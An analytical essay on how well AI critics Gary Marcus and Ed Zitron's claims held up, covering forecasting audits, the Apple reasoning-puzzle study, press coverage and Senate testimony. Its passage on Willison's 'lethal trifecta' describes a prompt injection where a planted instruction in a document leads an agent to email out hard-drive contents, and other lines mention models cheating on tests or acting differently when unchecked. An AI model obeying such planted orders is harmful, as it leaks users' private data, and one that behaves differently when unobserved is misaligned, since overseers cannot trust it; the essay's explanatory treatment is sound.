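Critics such as Marcus and Ongweso think that people who worry about superintelligence neglect those AI already harms. Marcus lists covert racism, deepfakes, propaganda, and discrimination in employment, insurance and housing. Read makes a related argument that the phrase "artificial general intelligence" encourages people to wait anxiously for a single moment when everything changes instead of examining what existing systems and institutions are doing.

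Safety researchers think the critics neglect what happens if the products work. Someone who expects AI to disappoint has little reason to ask what a very capable agent would do with access to a company's computers. Platformer asked critics to spend some time planning for a world in which scaling keeps working, even if they hoped it wouldn't.

The two concerns compete for attention, but neither is a reason to reject the other. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system needs to know both how often it misses a disease and whether it behaves the same way when nobody is checking. Good results on one don't make up for bad results on the other. The critics can point to victims who already exist and can be counted. The safety researchers' concern involves more guesswork, but waiting for a comparable count would be reckless if the harm could be permanent.

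Marcus accepted most of this in 2024. He was confident that returns from language models were diminishing, but he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He thought even a 5% chance of being wrong was reason to start preparing at once. He wanted a global treaty, and said such treaties tend to take about a decade.

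## Whether the failures faded as models improved

Safety researchers expect ordinary mistakes to become rarer as models improve, while Marcus expects them to persist as long as developers rely on language models alone. He has published examples of these mistakes since before ChatGPT, and Zitron has made forecasts since 2024, so by late 2026 there is a fairly long record to check. The record is hard to score because posts about a chatbot's wrong answer often also include forecasts about share prices.

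### The test lists

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of easy questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong, and took the failures as a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches. GPT-3, which was roughly a hundred times larger, answered most of them correctly. Marcus published 15 more questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 later answered most of those correctly.

Scott Alexander wrote about this cycle in 2022. He had predicted that new versions of the image generator DALL-E would soon fix its flaws, and he pointed to Marcus's lists as a precedent. He asked readers to imagine a test containing every reasoning problem one might put to a person, on which GPT-2 scores 20% and GPT-3 scores 40%. Marcus seemed to expect GPT-4 to do better, so Alexander asked why some later version shouldn't reach 100%. Marcus had not named any kind of problem that such models would never solve.

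Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. One child is a small sample, but the result weakens the argument that silly mistakes show a model lacks some faculty, since the child presumably had the same faculties as an adult and was just worse at using them.

Marcus granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly. He attributed this to more data and saw no sign that the models had gained any real understanding of the world. He offered to bet that he and Ernest Davis could find many failures in GPT-4's physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He thought the odds were close to 50–50 that larger networks would learn to reason without a new design. He made several forecasts instead, and one would have been a better bet. He gave a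 66% chance that before 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical questions, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old.

In early 2025, Benjamin Todd tested o1 with requests similar to those Marcus had just given ChatGPT. Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, and asked for a table of American states and the number of vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. The table left out several states. Todd paid $20 a month for o1, which listed all 50 states and made none of the mistakes Marcus had found. But Todd asked about vowels in American states rather than Canadian provinces, and he seems to have tried each request only once, so his test showed that o1 could do the work but not how often it would.

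Marcus usually replies that developers fix the published examples, which end up in the training data, without fixing the general weakness. That could explain what happened to the GPT-2 and GPT-3 lists. It doesn't explain Todd's result, because o1 was already available when Marcus asked his questions. But the internet has many tables of American states, so producing a correct one isn't strong evidence of general reasoning.

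### Telling a patch from an improvement

A fairly cheap experiment could settle this. Researchers would write several hundred new questions in each area Marcus named, keep them private, and give both these and the published questions to old and new models, several times each and in different wordings. Suppose the old model gets 40% of both sets right and the new model gets 95% of the published set. The new model would then score near 40% on the private set if developers had only patched the published examples, and near 95% if the models had really improved. A group of people should answer the same questions, for the reason Alexander's five-year-old suggests.

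Marcus's phrase was "robustly solved", which sets a higher standard than 95% accuracy. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a thousand questions, a tester needs about 3,000 answers without an error, because a model that failed exactly that often would still answer 3,000 questions correctly about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Neither Marcus's lists nor Todd's rerun included anywhere near that many questions. The Princeton group's reworded instructions are a partial test of robustness, and they still caused many models to make errors, which supports Marcus's view.

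### Luu's audit of Zitron

The forecasts are easier to check than the test lists because many included a date or a number. Luu, a software engineer who once worked at Google, asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying whether they should be right or wrong, then read or skimmed the posts behind them. Luu dropped predictions that were untestable or bound to come true, scored the ones that had come due, and concluded that Zitron was wrong about nearly everything and reasoned badly.

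The clearest mistake concerns Gemini, Google's chatbot. Zitron called Google's target of 500 million users "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and said it should have been the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Gemini reached 750 million users by the end of the year. Willison separately quotes Pichai as saying the Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users. These are Google's own counts, and they include people who open the app only once a month, but Zitron's claim was about the number of users and it was wrong. The counts are not evidence that Gemini's answers were good.

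Luu examined at length a November 2024 talk in which Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. The three companies' financial results since then look nothing like those of dying or stagnant businesses.

| Company | Revenue, 2023 | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit, 2023 | Operating profit, 2025 |
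|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | $47 billion | $83 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $403 billion | $84 billion | $129 billion |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | $101 billion | $143 billion |

The more recent figures fit Zitron's argument slightly better. In the first half of 2026, Meta's revenue grew by 30% but its profit by only 10%, so its costs were rising faster than its sales. Spending on AI may well be part of the reason, which would support his complaint that AI costs too much, though not his claim that Meta was dying.

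Zitron's worst forecasts were about capability. A forum commenter, simianwords, quotes him writing in 2024 that generative AI was "inherently limited by its architecture" and showed no sign of being able to do much more than it already did. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year, and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu points out that these statements together imply almost no progress since 2023.

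Zitron argued in 2024 that hallucinations were about as rare as they would ever get, and that this limited what the models could do. Luu had already noticed that year that a model could write halfway decent code if a program ran it in a loop until the code compiled and passed its tests. The model still made mistakes, but fewer of them reached the user. Marcus can fairly cite this as support, since a compiler is the kind of rule-based tool he recommends combining with models, but Zitron can't, because he had predicted that the results would not improve.

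Luu admits to many of the audit's flaws. ChatGPT chose the sample, and one person did the scoring, after four hours' sleep and with obvious contempt for the material. Luu expects the post to contain several errors, and revised one entry after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably meant GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. Luu also left out a prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which held up when OpenAI raised the money.

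It is reasonable to leave out the forecast that OpenAI would "collapse or raise money", because correct forecasts of near-certainties can improve a forecaster's score without showing any skill. OpenAI had itself projected that its costs would exceed its revenue, so one of the two outcomes was close to certain. A common measure of forecasting, the Brier score, averages (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 99.9% to something that fails to happen scores 0.998 on that forecast, and the worst possible score is 1. Adding ten correct forecasts of near-certainties at the same confidence would bring the average down to about 0.09.

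Treating Zitron's insults as probabilities is less reasonable. Luu would put Zitron's confidence in some predictions at "six 9s or above", or at least 99.9999%, based on lines like the one about firing Pichai. Zitron never gave a number, and people who write angrily for a living exaggerate. He was still wrong about Gemini by a wide margin. Luu has also reviewed the forecasts of the programmer Steve Yegge and rated them highly, so he probably isn't harsh on Zitron just out of habit.

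Lee's check of Zitron's spreadsheet, which Luu quotes, is narrower and harder to dispute. Besides the errors in February, March and late summer, Lee found that the spreadsheet skipped 21 October to 1 November, and another reader noticed that it included a 30 February. The missing ten days of February and the doubled ten days of March roughly cancel out, but the later gaps removed about six weeks of revenue. If Anthropic's sales were growing through 2025, those weeks were among the best of the year, which would explain why Zitron's total of $3.6 billion was so low. The mistake undermines his suspicions about Anthropic's accounts but is unrelated to how well Claude works.

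### Goldblatt's count of Marcus's claims

Marcus fares much better than Zitron in Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. Goldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT extract every testable claim from the 474 posts Marcus had published since May 2022. The models found 2,218 claims and scored them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Among the claims that could be settled, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and his specific, technical claims held up best.

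The results differ by type of claim. In a discussion on the programmers' site frontpage, Goldblatt said the two models agreed most clearly about security weaknesses and the bubble. Marcus's security claims held up, but a commenter noted that Goldblatt's own write-up counted Marcus's best-known claims, his predictions of a crash, as wrong.

No person checked the verdicts. Claude scored the claims from its own judgement, without a published table of evidence. As a cross-check, ChatGPT compared 164 themes with documents from AI companies, and one commenter asked why OpenAI's blog would ever confirm that OpenAI had a problem. Goldblatt conceded that it was circular to have a language model score claims about language models. If Marcus is right about how unreliable these models are, their finding that he is right deserves little weight. Goldblatt invited readers to check any verdict that looked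 wrong, but another commenter refused, saying Goldblatt should have done that work himself.

Counting claims also gives extra weight to repetition. If the 164 themes cover all 2,218 claims, each theme contains about 14 on average, so a safe point that Marcus made every few weeks could count dozens of times. One commenter accused him of pairing undisputed claims, such as that language models make mistakes, with untestable forecasts. Another suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true premise would count for less when Marcus used it to support a false conclusion. That would be a better audit, but it would take much more work. It would probably lower his score, though it is hard to guess by how much.

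### Proofs and ordinary errors

An unsolved problem is the best private test question because nobody can have put the answer in the training data. By that standard, the evidence of late 2026 is strongly against the idea that developers only patch published examples. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes what the Lean community checked before certifying Alpöge's proof: that the formal statement matches the hypothesis mathematicians care about, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. These checks establish that the hypothesis is true, though they don't explain why.

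Marcus argues that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge, who steered it for months. That seems right about this proof, but the argument is weaker for the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, since most of them came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises. To judge reliability from those results, a reader would also need to know how many prompts produced nothing or a wrong proof.

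Models have also become better at finding other people's mistakes. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Luu got more mixed results from asking ChatGPT and Claude to check the Zitron audit. Both found real errors, and Luu thought such checks had gone from nearly useless to "halfway decent" in a year. ChatGPT found everything Claude did and more, but it also flagged things that weren't errors, including jokes.

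Hallucination is harder to sum up in one number, because the rate depends on what people ask and on how often a model declines to answer. Suppose two models face the same 100 hard questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B answers 50, gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and declines the rest. Model A hallucinates on 40% of the questions, and Model B on 5%, or 10% of those it answered. A test that counts only right answers would still rank A above B. Kalai and colleagues blamed this kind of scoring for encouraging models to guess confidently. A falling rate could therefore mean that models have learned more or that they decline to answer more often. Either change would help a lawyer, but only the first would count against Marcus's view of what networks can learn.

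The failures haven't gone away. The Ohio court suspended the lawyer, partly over invented cases, four days after Alpöge released his proof. Charlotin's database can't show whether the rate is rising or falling, and some of its rulings concern work done with much older models. Prompt injection also persists. Single attacks on the best models now rarely work, but a persistent attacker often still gets through.

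Zitron's claim that the models could do little more than they did in 2024 was badly wrong. Marcus's claim that they can't be trusted unchecked has held up much better, partly because it is much weaker. Alexander was right that the particular failures would fade, and he never promised that none would remain.

### The market in November 2026

Marcus and Zitron also predicted that the money would run out, and in November 2026 investors briefly seemed to agree. *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was worth about $70 trillion at its record on 6 October. Over the next six weeks it lost more than 11%, or roughly $8 trillion. During the decline, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. When Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, its shares rose 33% in a day and the S&P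 500 regained about $3 trillion.

Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reports more gains by 27 November, though the index was still heading for its worst November since 2008. A week later, falls in AI shares wiped out that week's gains, according to Choe's *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 closed at 7,297 on 4 December, almost unchanged from the previous Friday.

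The market as a whole is in a correction, which usually means a fall of 10% or more, rather than a bear market, which generally means a fall of 20%. Some AI companies have done far worse. Marcus made a good, specific call in September 2025, when he declared "peak bubble" over Oracle's deal with OpenAI. In *Game over, man* (2026), he calculated on 16 November that Oracle had lost about 61% since then.

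His general forecast is harder to judge. Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, because companies using similar methods and data would end up in a price war and make little profit. Three years later he could point to lower prices, more competition and few profits. But in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he admitted that inflated valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. He blamed their fall largely on Huang's departure, since Nvidia had been financing many of its own customers. A few days earlier, Marcus had written that nothing about the Huang affair was "on my bingo card", and Huang returned within a week of Marcus writing "Game over, man".

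In the same November post, Marcus connected the finances to reliability, citing studies that found little return on AI spending. He allowed that the systems might be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. This careful argument could be right even if models become very good. He was less careful when he added that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused a large Microsoft outage that week. The Associated Press later reported that Microsoft said AI was not the cause.

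Zitron complained on 20 November that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". The two are different for a reader who wants to know whether a company is sound, but a forecast with no date is very likely to come true eventually. If a crash has a 15% chance of happening in any given year, someone who predicts one every year has a 56% chance of being right within five years without knowing anything about AI. Luu quotes Zitron deciding that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and finds that he made fewer dated predictions afterwards.

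In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) similarly thought AI shares were probably a bubble, but he was less confident than he had been about American housing 20 years earlier, because the technology is so new. Unlike "game over", this more cautious judgement is compatible with the recovery of 23 November.

Even a full crash would not show that the models had failed. Nvidia's quarterly revenue passed $100 billion for the first time while its shares were falling, and Luu argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic both became worthless, their existing models would still change a good deal of work. Better behaviour doesn't guarantee sales. The Astra version of GPT-6.2 had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests, but the media reports that Xinhua cites mention a muted response to GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's annualised revenue was stuck at about $50 billion at the end of November,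 nearly 20% below its internal target.

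## How journalists used the critics

Newspapers had been quoting Marcus and Zitron for years before Goldblatt and Luu published their audits in 2026. Readers of those stories saw the critics' judgements but had little idea how the critics' earlier ones had turned out. In a few cases it is possible to follow a judgement from a newsletter into the press and compare the wording.

### Two articles in The Economist

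In September 2025 The Economist ran two articles within a week about Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Alex Hern, the magazine's AI writer, interviewed Willison for the longer one, according to Willison's blog post *Why AI systems might never be secure* (2025).

Hern's article kept nearly all the important parts of Willison's argument. Several passages, which a reader copied into the forum thread *Can AI Ever Be Secure?*, begin by explaining that the problem arises because a language model receives data and instructions as one string of text. In Hern's example, someone asks an agent to summarise a thousand-page document, compare it with private files and email the result to colleagues. If the document contains a planted order to send the contents of the hard drive to a stranger, the agent will probably do that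 too. Hern listed all three ingredients and credited Willison with naming the combination. He also reported Willison's worry that nobody would take the risk seriously until a thief had used it to steal millions of dollars. Willison called the article the clearest explanation he had seen in a mainstream publication.

A few days later The Economist published an unsigned editorial, which appeared in print as *Why AI coders need to start thinking like mechanical engineers* (2025). It described the trifecta accurately, without mentioning Willison, and warned ordinary users that they could create it by accident when they installed apps. It advised leaving a safety margin, as Victorian bridge builders did. For AI this might mean using a stronger model than the job needs, limiting how many queries a system accepts from outside, and making sure it fails safely.

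Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”*, wrote that he liked this article "a lot less". He agreed that tolerances and redundancy suit most software built on language models, but thought they did not suit its defence against attackers, who will search for whatever gets through.

The bridge comparison leaves out attackers who can try many targets, as the proposed limit on queries shows. If a model resists 99% of attacks and its owner accepts only ten messages from any one stranger, the stranger's chance of success falls to about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). But an attacker who sends ten messages to each of a thousand companies will break into about 96 of them. The limit helps each company, and it would be enough if the failures were accidents, but it does little to stop an attacker who doesn't care which companies they break into.

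The leader also argued that because models are probabilistic, a "deterministic approach to safety" is inadequate. That doesn't follow, because Willison's fixed rule of closing the channels through which a system can send data out works however randomly the model behaves. The leader's advice not to hand an AI system "the keys to the kingdom" came closest to his view, but limiting access to secrets is weaker than removing one of the three abilities.

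Within a week, The Economist had dropped Willison's remedy but kept his phrase, "lethal trifecta". The Nightly, an Australian publication, reprinted the leader as *Large Language Models and how to stop AI’s ‘lethal trifecta’*. The headline implies that there is a way to stop the trifecta, but Willison thought one was missing.

Neither article confused prompt injection with misalignment. One participant in the forum thread came closer, moving from planted instructions to the "alignment problem" and citing chatbots' failure to follow security rules as evidence of it. The same person thought what people call deception is just a chatbot trying to satisfy its prompt. A single comment is little evidence about readers in general, but it shows how easily a clear account of one problem can lead to a discussion of the other.

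### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. They compared these with similar models that answer more directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, on four kinds of puzzle that they could make larger one piece at a time. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones.

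The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of N discs needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so seven discs take 127 and eight take 255. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus reported that Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc puzzle almost never.

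That drop is too steep for random errors. Solving eight discs means solving seven twice, plus one move, so a model that made only occasional errors would fall from 80% on seven discs to about 64% (0.8²) on eight. The models may have lacked a general method, as Marcus believes, or they may have quit early, since the researchers noticed that models reasoned less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead researcher, told Marcus that giving the models the solution procedure didn't help, which favours Marcus's explanation.

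Marcus called the study "pretty devastating" to language models, though he put a question mark in his headline. He acknowledged a weakness in the argument, that many people fail at eight discs too, but replied that people invented computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably. Without reliability, he added, "good luck getting to 'alignment' or 'safety'". He thus treated reliability as a precondition for alignment, though a reliable system can still have the wrong aim.

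The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (2025) quoted Marcus's verdict almost at once. The editors began the line under the headline with "Pretty devastating", which looks there like a general verdict on the study. Further down, the reporter attributed the phrase to Marcus, "a US academic who has become a prominent voice of caution". The first version of the story didn't mention his newsletter, but the editors added a mention about three hours later.

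The Guardian's reporter left out Marcus's point about human limits. The reporter also summarized the results without the medium puzzles, on which the reasoning models won, writing only that standard models beat reasoning models on easy tasks and that both collapsed on hard ones. An academic quoted near the end of the article did mention that reasoning models performed well on the medium puzzles. Sourcing Innovation's *Apple Demonstrates AI Collapse*, a post on a blog about corporate purchasing, quoted the reporter's summary sentence as the key finding and concluded that language models "ARE NOT ready for the tasks they are being sold for". A buyer who relied on the post would have thought that reasoning models were worse at easy work and no better at anything else.

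On 10 June The Guardian also published an opinion piece by Marcus, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, which reworked the newsletter post. It kept the admission about human limits, left out the line about alignment and safety, and reached a stronger conclusion. In the newsletter, Marcus had written that nobody could drop o3 or Claude into a complex problem and expect it to work reliably. In the newspaper he added that "we can never fully trust generative AI". The puzzles are reasonable evidence for the first claim, which is about particular models on sale in 2025, but no test of those models could establish the second, which also covers every later model.

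Other outlets varied in how much they kept:

| Outlet | What its readers got |
|---|---|
| Information Age, published by the Australian Computer Society (ACS) | All three results, Marcus's sentence about reliability, and the researchers' warning that puzzles are a "narrow slice" of reasoning |
| Ars Technica | A cautious statement that the models' answers were consistent with matching patterns from training |
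| Security Magazine | The collapse and the easy tasks, in much the same words as The Guardian |
| RCR Wireless | A headline announcing that Apple had debunked the "AGI myth" |

ACS's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds* included the qualifications despite being a short news story. Edwards (2025) also included them in *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly “reason” through problems*, written for Ars Technica, and connected Apple's result to a separate test in which the same models did badly on new mathematical proofs. The headline of RCR Wireless' *Work-shy AI collapses under questioning* went well beyond the evidence, since failing at a large puzzle doesn't settle whether anyone can build artificial general intelligence.

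Marcus was only partly responsible for this coverage. Reporters demonstrably took from him the word "devastating" and his argument that the result made AGI from language models unlikely. But the phrase "complete accuracy collapse" comes from the Apple researchers, who also suggested that current methods might face "fundamental barriers". Security Magazine's *Advanced AI Experiences “Complete Accuracy Collapse” When Given Complex Problems* (2025) was repeating Apple's phrase, perhaps by way of The Guardian.

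### What happened to the rebuttals

The most widely shared reply to Apple's paper was by Alex Lawsen, who said Claude Opus wrote most of it. It first circulated as "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" and was later retitled *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen and Claude argued that the Apple team had confused reasoning with the ability to type out a very long answer, and had included puzzles with no solution. But The Decoder reported that Lawsen had meant the paper as a joke, that it was full of errors, and that he was surprised how many people took it seriously.

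Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used the confession to dismiss the reply. That was a fair comment on the people who had shared it without checking, but it doesn't answer both objections. A score of zero on a puzzle with no solution is not evidence about reasoning, whoever points this out. The objection about length is weaker for the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, since its 255 moves written out once would fill only a few pages, but much stronger for towers that need thousands of moves.

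The Decoder also reported a more serious objection from Lawrence Chan, who asked why anyone should judge a language model alone when products such as ChatGPT give it a code interpreter and internet access. A model with those tools can write a short program that solves the tower at any size. Marcus had partly anticipated this in his newsletter. He conceded that models can write code to make up for their weaknesses but said that even this wasn't reliable. Two readers replied under the republished version that chatbots had solved eight and nine discs for them. These were isolated successes, one of them with code, so they don't answer Marcus's point about reliability.

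The rebuttals seem to have reached fewer general readers than the original claim. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* covered both the study and Lawsen's reply, but for an audience that already followed the industry. Much of the other discussion passed between blogs. Marcus collected seven replies in his newsletter in order to answer them. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thanked him for putting the best rebuttals in one place, and Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025) quoted Willison. The Guardian printed letters by Hayman and Taylor, *How AI pales in the face of human intelligence and ingenuity*, and both agreed with Marcus about AI's limits.

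These are examples, not a count, so the imbalance could be smaller than it looks. It also has an ordinary explanation. Apple's claim that AI collapses was news, but the objection that some of its puzzles may have been unfair was a correction to a story many readers had missed.

Willison thought the study had received far more attention than it deserved, and he blamed its title for attracting people who already believed that language models were overhyped junk. He didn't care whether the models were on the road to AGI, only whether they were useful to someone who understood their limits. Marcus replied that he could accept that the models had some use and still dispute claims that AGI was imminent. Most of the coverage focused on the prospects for AGI, as Marcus did, rather than on whether the models were useful.

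The most pessimistic reading of the results has held up poorly. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told The Guardian that they implied a potential "cul-de-sac" for the current approach, but less than a year later a reasoning model settled Erdős's question about distances.

### GPT-5 in The New Yorker

Two months after the Apple study, OpenAI released GPT-5. Marcus had written in June that several attempts to build a model worthy of the name GPT-5 had failed, so the press could treat the release as a test of his views on scaling. Many users found the new model a smaller improvement than they had expected. Within a week, The New Yorker published "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" by the computer scientist Cal Newport.

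Newport interviewed both Marcus and Zitron, which makes this one of the clearest cases of influence. Zitron told him that generative AI was a fifty-billion-dollar market, not a trillion-dollar one, and Marcus thought it might reach a hundred billion. Zitron's figure was too low, since OpenAI's annualised revenue alone has since reached it, but the market is still far from a trillion dollars.

The headline was about whether AI's capabilities would improve much, and fairly soon they did. The disappointment with GPT-5 was real, but it concerned one release, judged against two years of promotion. It was poor evidence about the next release, and no evidence about how often GPT-5 failed at a given job or what it was trying to do.

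Many other reporters were unimpressed by GPT-5, and their stories resemble Marcus's writing. The resemblance is weak evidence that they drew on him, because anyone could ask ChatGPT a question and see a silly answer without having read a newsletter. Only a quotation, a link or an interview can show that a story came from one of the critics.

Critics also drew on journalists, as when Marcus published Newport's email about the Erdős result. Readers who saw the same doubts in The New Yorker and in Marcus's newsletter might have taken them for two independent opinions, although the two men had been consulting each other.

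### Academic, engineer, outsider

News stories usually introduce Marcus by his academic background. The Guardian and Information Age called him an academic, and Hoffmann called him a cognitive scientist. Hern described Willison as independent and said he sits on the board of the Python Software Foundation, which supports a widely used programming language. In each case the reporter gave readers a reason to trust the critic other than his blogging.

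The Guardian's profile of Zitron, which Briefly excerpts, calls him "the perfect outsider figure", a loner who saw the trouble coming while nobody listened. The writer compares him to Michael Burry, the investor Christian Bale played in The Big Short, and wonders which film star might play Zitron. The writer also describes him as "colourfully obnoxious but doggedly detail-oriented", and a user of his online forum calls him a lighthouse in a storm.

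The comparison is entertaining, but it assumes its conclusion. Burry is famous because the housing market did crash. A profile that casts Zitron in the same role before any comparable crash in AI encourages readers to treat his being alone as a sign that he is right. "Detail-oriented" is also a generous description, since his revenue spreadsheet included the date 30 February.

Wired's profile covered the public relations firm that Zitron runs, which complicates the picture of a loner. As a publicist, he knows what reporters need. In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, Zitron explains his success partly by saying "I do a good photo shoot, I do a good interview". He adds that when something happens he usually has a few thousand words about it, which makes him a convenient source for journalists on deadline. He also describes himself there as an outsider who never earned his stripes in the traditional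 way, so he too promotes the image in the Guardian. Luu suspects, partly because of the Wired profile, that Zitron may not mean all of it.

Luu says people cite Zitron because he seems to have looked at the numbers. Someone who already dislikes AI can point to a writer who is just as angry and has figures to cite. Luu thinks the figures often don't support the argument. In the talk where he called Meta a dying company, for instance, Zitron seems to have relied on an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users instead of on Meta's own figures. Luu also quotes the programmer Juho Snellman, who complains that Zitron's essays link to plenty of sources but the sources often say something quite different.

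Checking such work is slow. Luu estimates that answering the first 90 seconds of the talk would take 30 to 60 minutes, even with all the facts at hand. At that rate, a half-hour talk would take 10 to 20 hours. Few reporters have that much time for one quotation, so they may trust the numbers or attribute them without checking.

Luu's explanation is plausible, but Luu based it on programmers' forums and Reddit and didn't study journalists. It fits the Guardian's praise for Zitron's attention to detail, but it fits Newport's article less well, since Newport asked Zitron for a forecast and could compare it with Marcus's.

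### What the studies measured

The larger studies of AI coverage provide more information about its topics than about the people it quotes. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how news articles, research press releases, YouTube videos, TikTok videos and Reddit posts described language models in health between December 2022 and December 2024. After removing irrelevant material, they had 21,773 items, including 2,254 news articles. They used a language model to label most of the content and compared samples of its labels with human judgements.

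News articles were neutral in tone on average, while most other media were positive, and they were the most likely to place a story in a wider social context. But 74.9% of them presented language models through particular events or cases, and only 31.5% discussed broader patterns (an article could do both).

Risks to information came up in 78.9% of the news articles, more than any other kind of risk. Zhou and colleagues found that most of this coverage was about separate incidents of bad information, such as an invented citation or a wrong answer. The articles almost never explained why the errors happen. Fewer than 3% explained that a language model generates probable text instead of looking facts up, compared with 31% of YouTube videos, many of which were long tutorials. There were some labelling errors, but far too few to explain a gap that large.

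A reader of such coverage would know that chatbots make things up but would have little idea whether better training, a database or a human check might help. Hern's article was unusual because it explained why chatbots make things up before it described the danger. The critics often explain the causes. Marcus's newsletter post, for example, discussed training data at length, but the Guardian's news story quoted only his conclusion.

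The study can't show whether journalists distinguish unreliable systems from misaligned ones. Zhou and colleagues sorted risks into four groups: harm to individuals, to human care, to the information people rely on, and to the accountability of technology. None of these groups is specifically for systems that pursue their own aims. They also studied only health coverage, where a wrong answer is the most obvious danger, so coverage of coding agents or cybersecurity might look quite different.

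They also didn't record whom the articles quoted. An older study, *An Industry-Led Debate* by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), did count sources in British coverage of AI. About a third came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. The study came out four years before ChatGPT, when most of the newsletters discussed here didn't exist yet.

No study seems to have counted how often news stories about AI cite independent critics such as Marcus and Zitron, so it is unclear whether the press quotes them more than it quotes safety researchers. Luu calls Zitron the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu has seen, but that is an impression rather than a count.

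For a useful count of how often journalists drew on the critics, researchers would have to take a random sample of articles, list everyone quoted, and find out where each quotation first appeared. A search for the word "newsletter" alone would have missed the first version of the Guardian's story on Apple. Researchers would also have to look for borrowed phrases, because checking only the names of people quoted would identify Hern's article on the lethal trifecta but miss the editorial that followed it.

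## How governments and buyers used the critics

A critic's influence on laws and official guidance is harder to trace than influence on the press, because officials seldom say where they got an idea. The best evidence is an official document that names the critic. A borrowed term is weaker evidence, because terms spread and people forget who coined them. A similar idea is weaker still, because officials may have thought of it themselves. Official documents have named both Marcus and Willison, but only Willison's work is a clear source for official advice.

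### Marcus before the Senate

On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee questioned Marcus alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, introduced Marcus as someone known for anticipating AI's current limitations "decades in advance" (transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

Marcus told the senators that many risks came from the "inherent unreliability of current systems". A chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist. Some of his other examples had little to do with factual errors. One system had advised a user posing as a girl of 13 on deceiving her parents so that she could go away with a man of 31. The advice may have been competent, but the system shouldn't have given it. Marcus called all these systems "bulls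 in a china shop", which fits both a clumsy system and one that ignores what people want.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Marcus's first was a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Before a product reached 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". Kennedy replied that he wasn't sure he agreed. Marcus also wanted an agency that could monitor systems after release and recall them, and research funding to make models more trustworthy rather than just bigger. He later said that developers should have to show outside scientists that a system's benefits outweighed its harms before getting a licence.

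The power to recall matters because a review before release will miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in a million conversations. A reviewer who runs 100,000 test conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing one. If 100 million people each have one conversation a day after release, about 100 will get a dangerous answer every day.

Altman also proposed a licensing agency, tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent audits. Senator Lindsey Graham had already pressed all three witnesses on licensing, and only Montgomery had resisted a new agency. Altman or Graham could therefore have influenced a later licensing plan as much as Marcus did.

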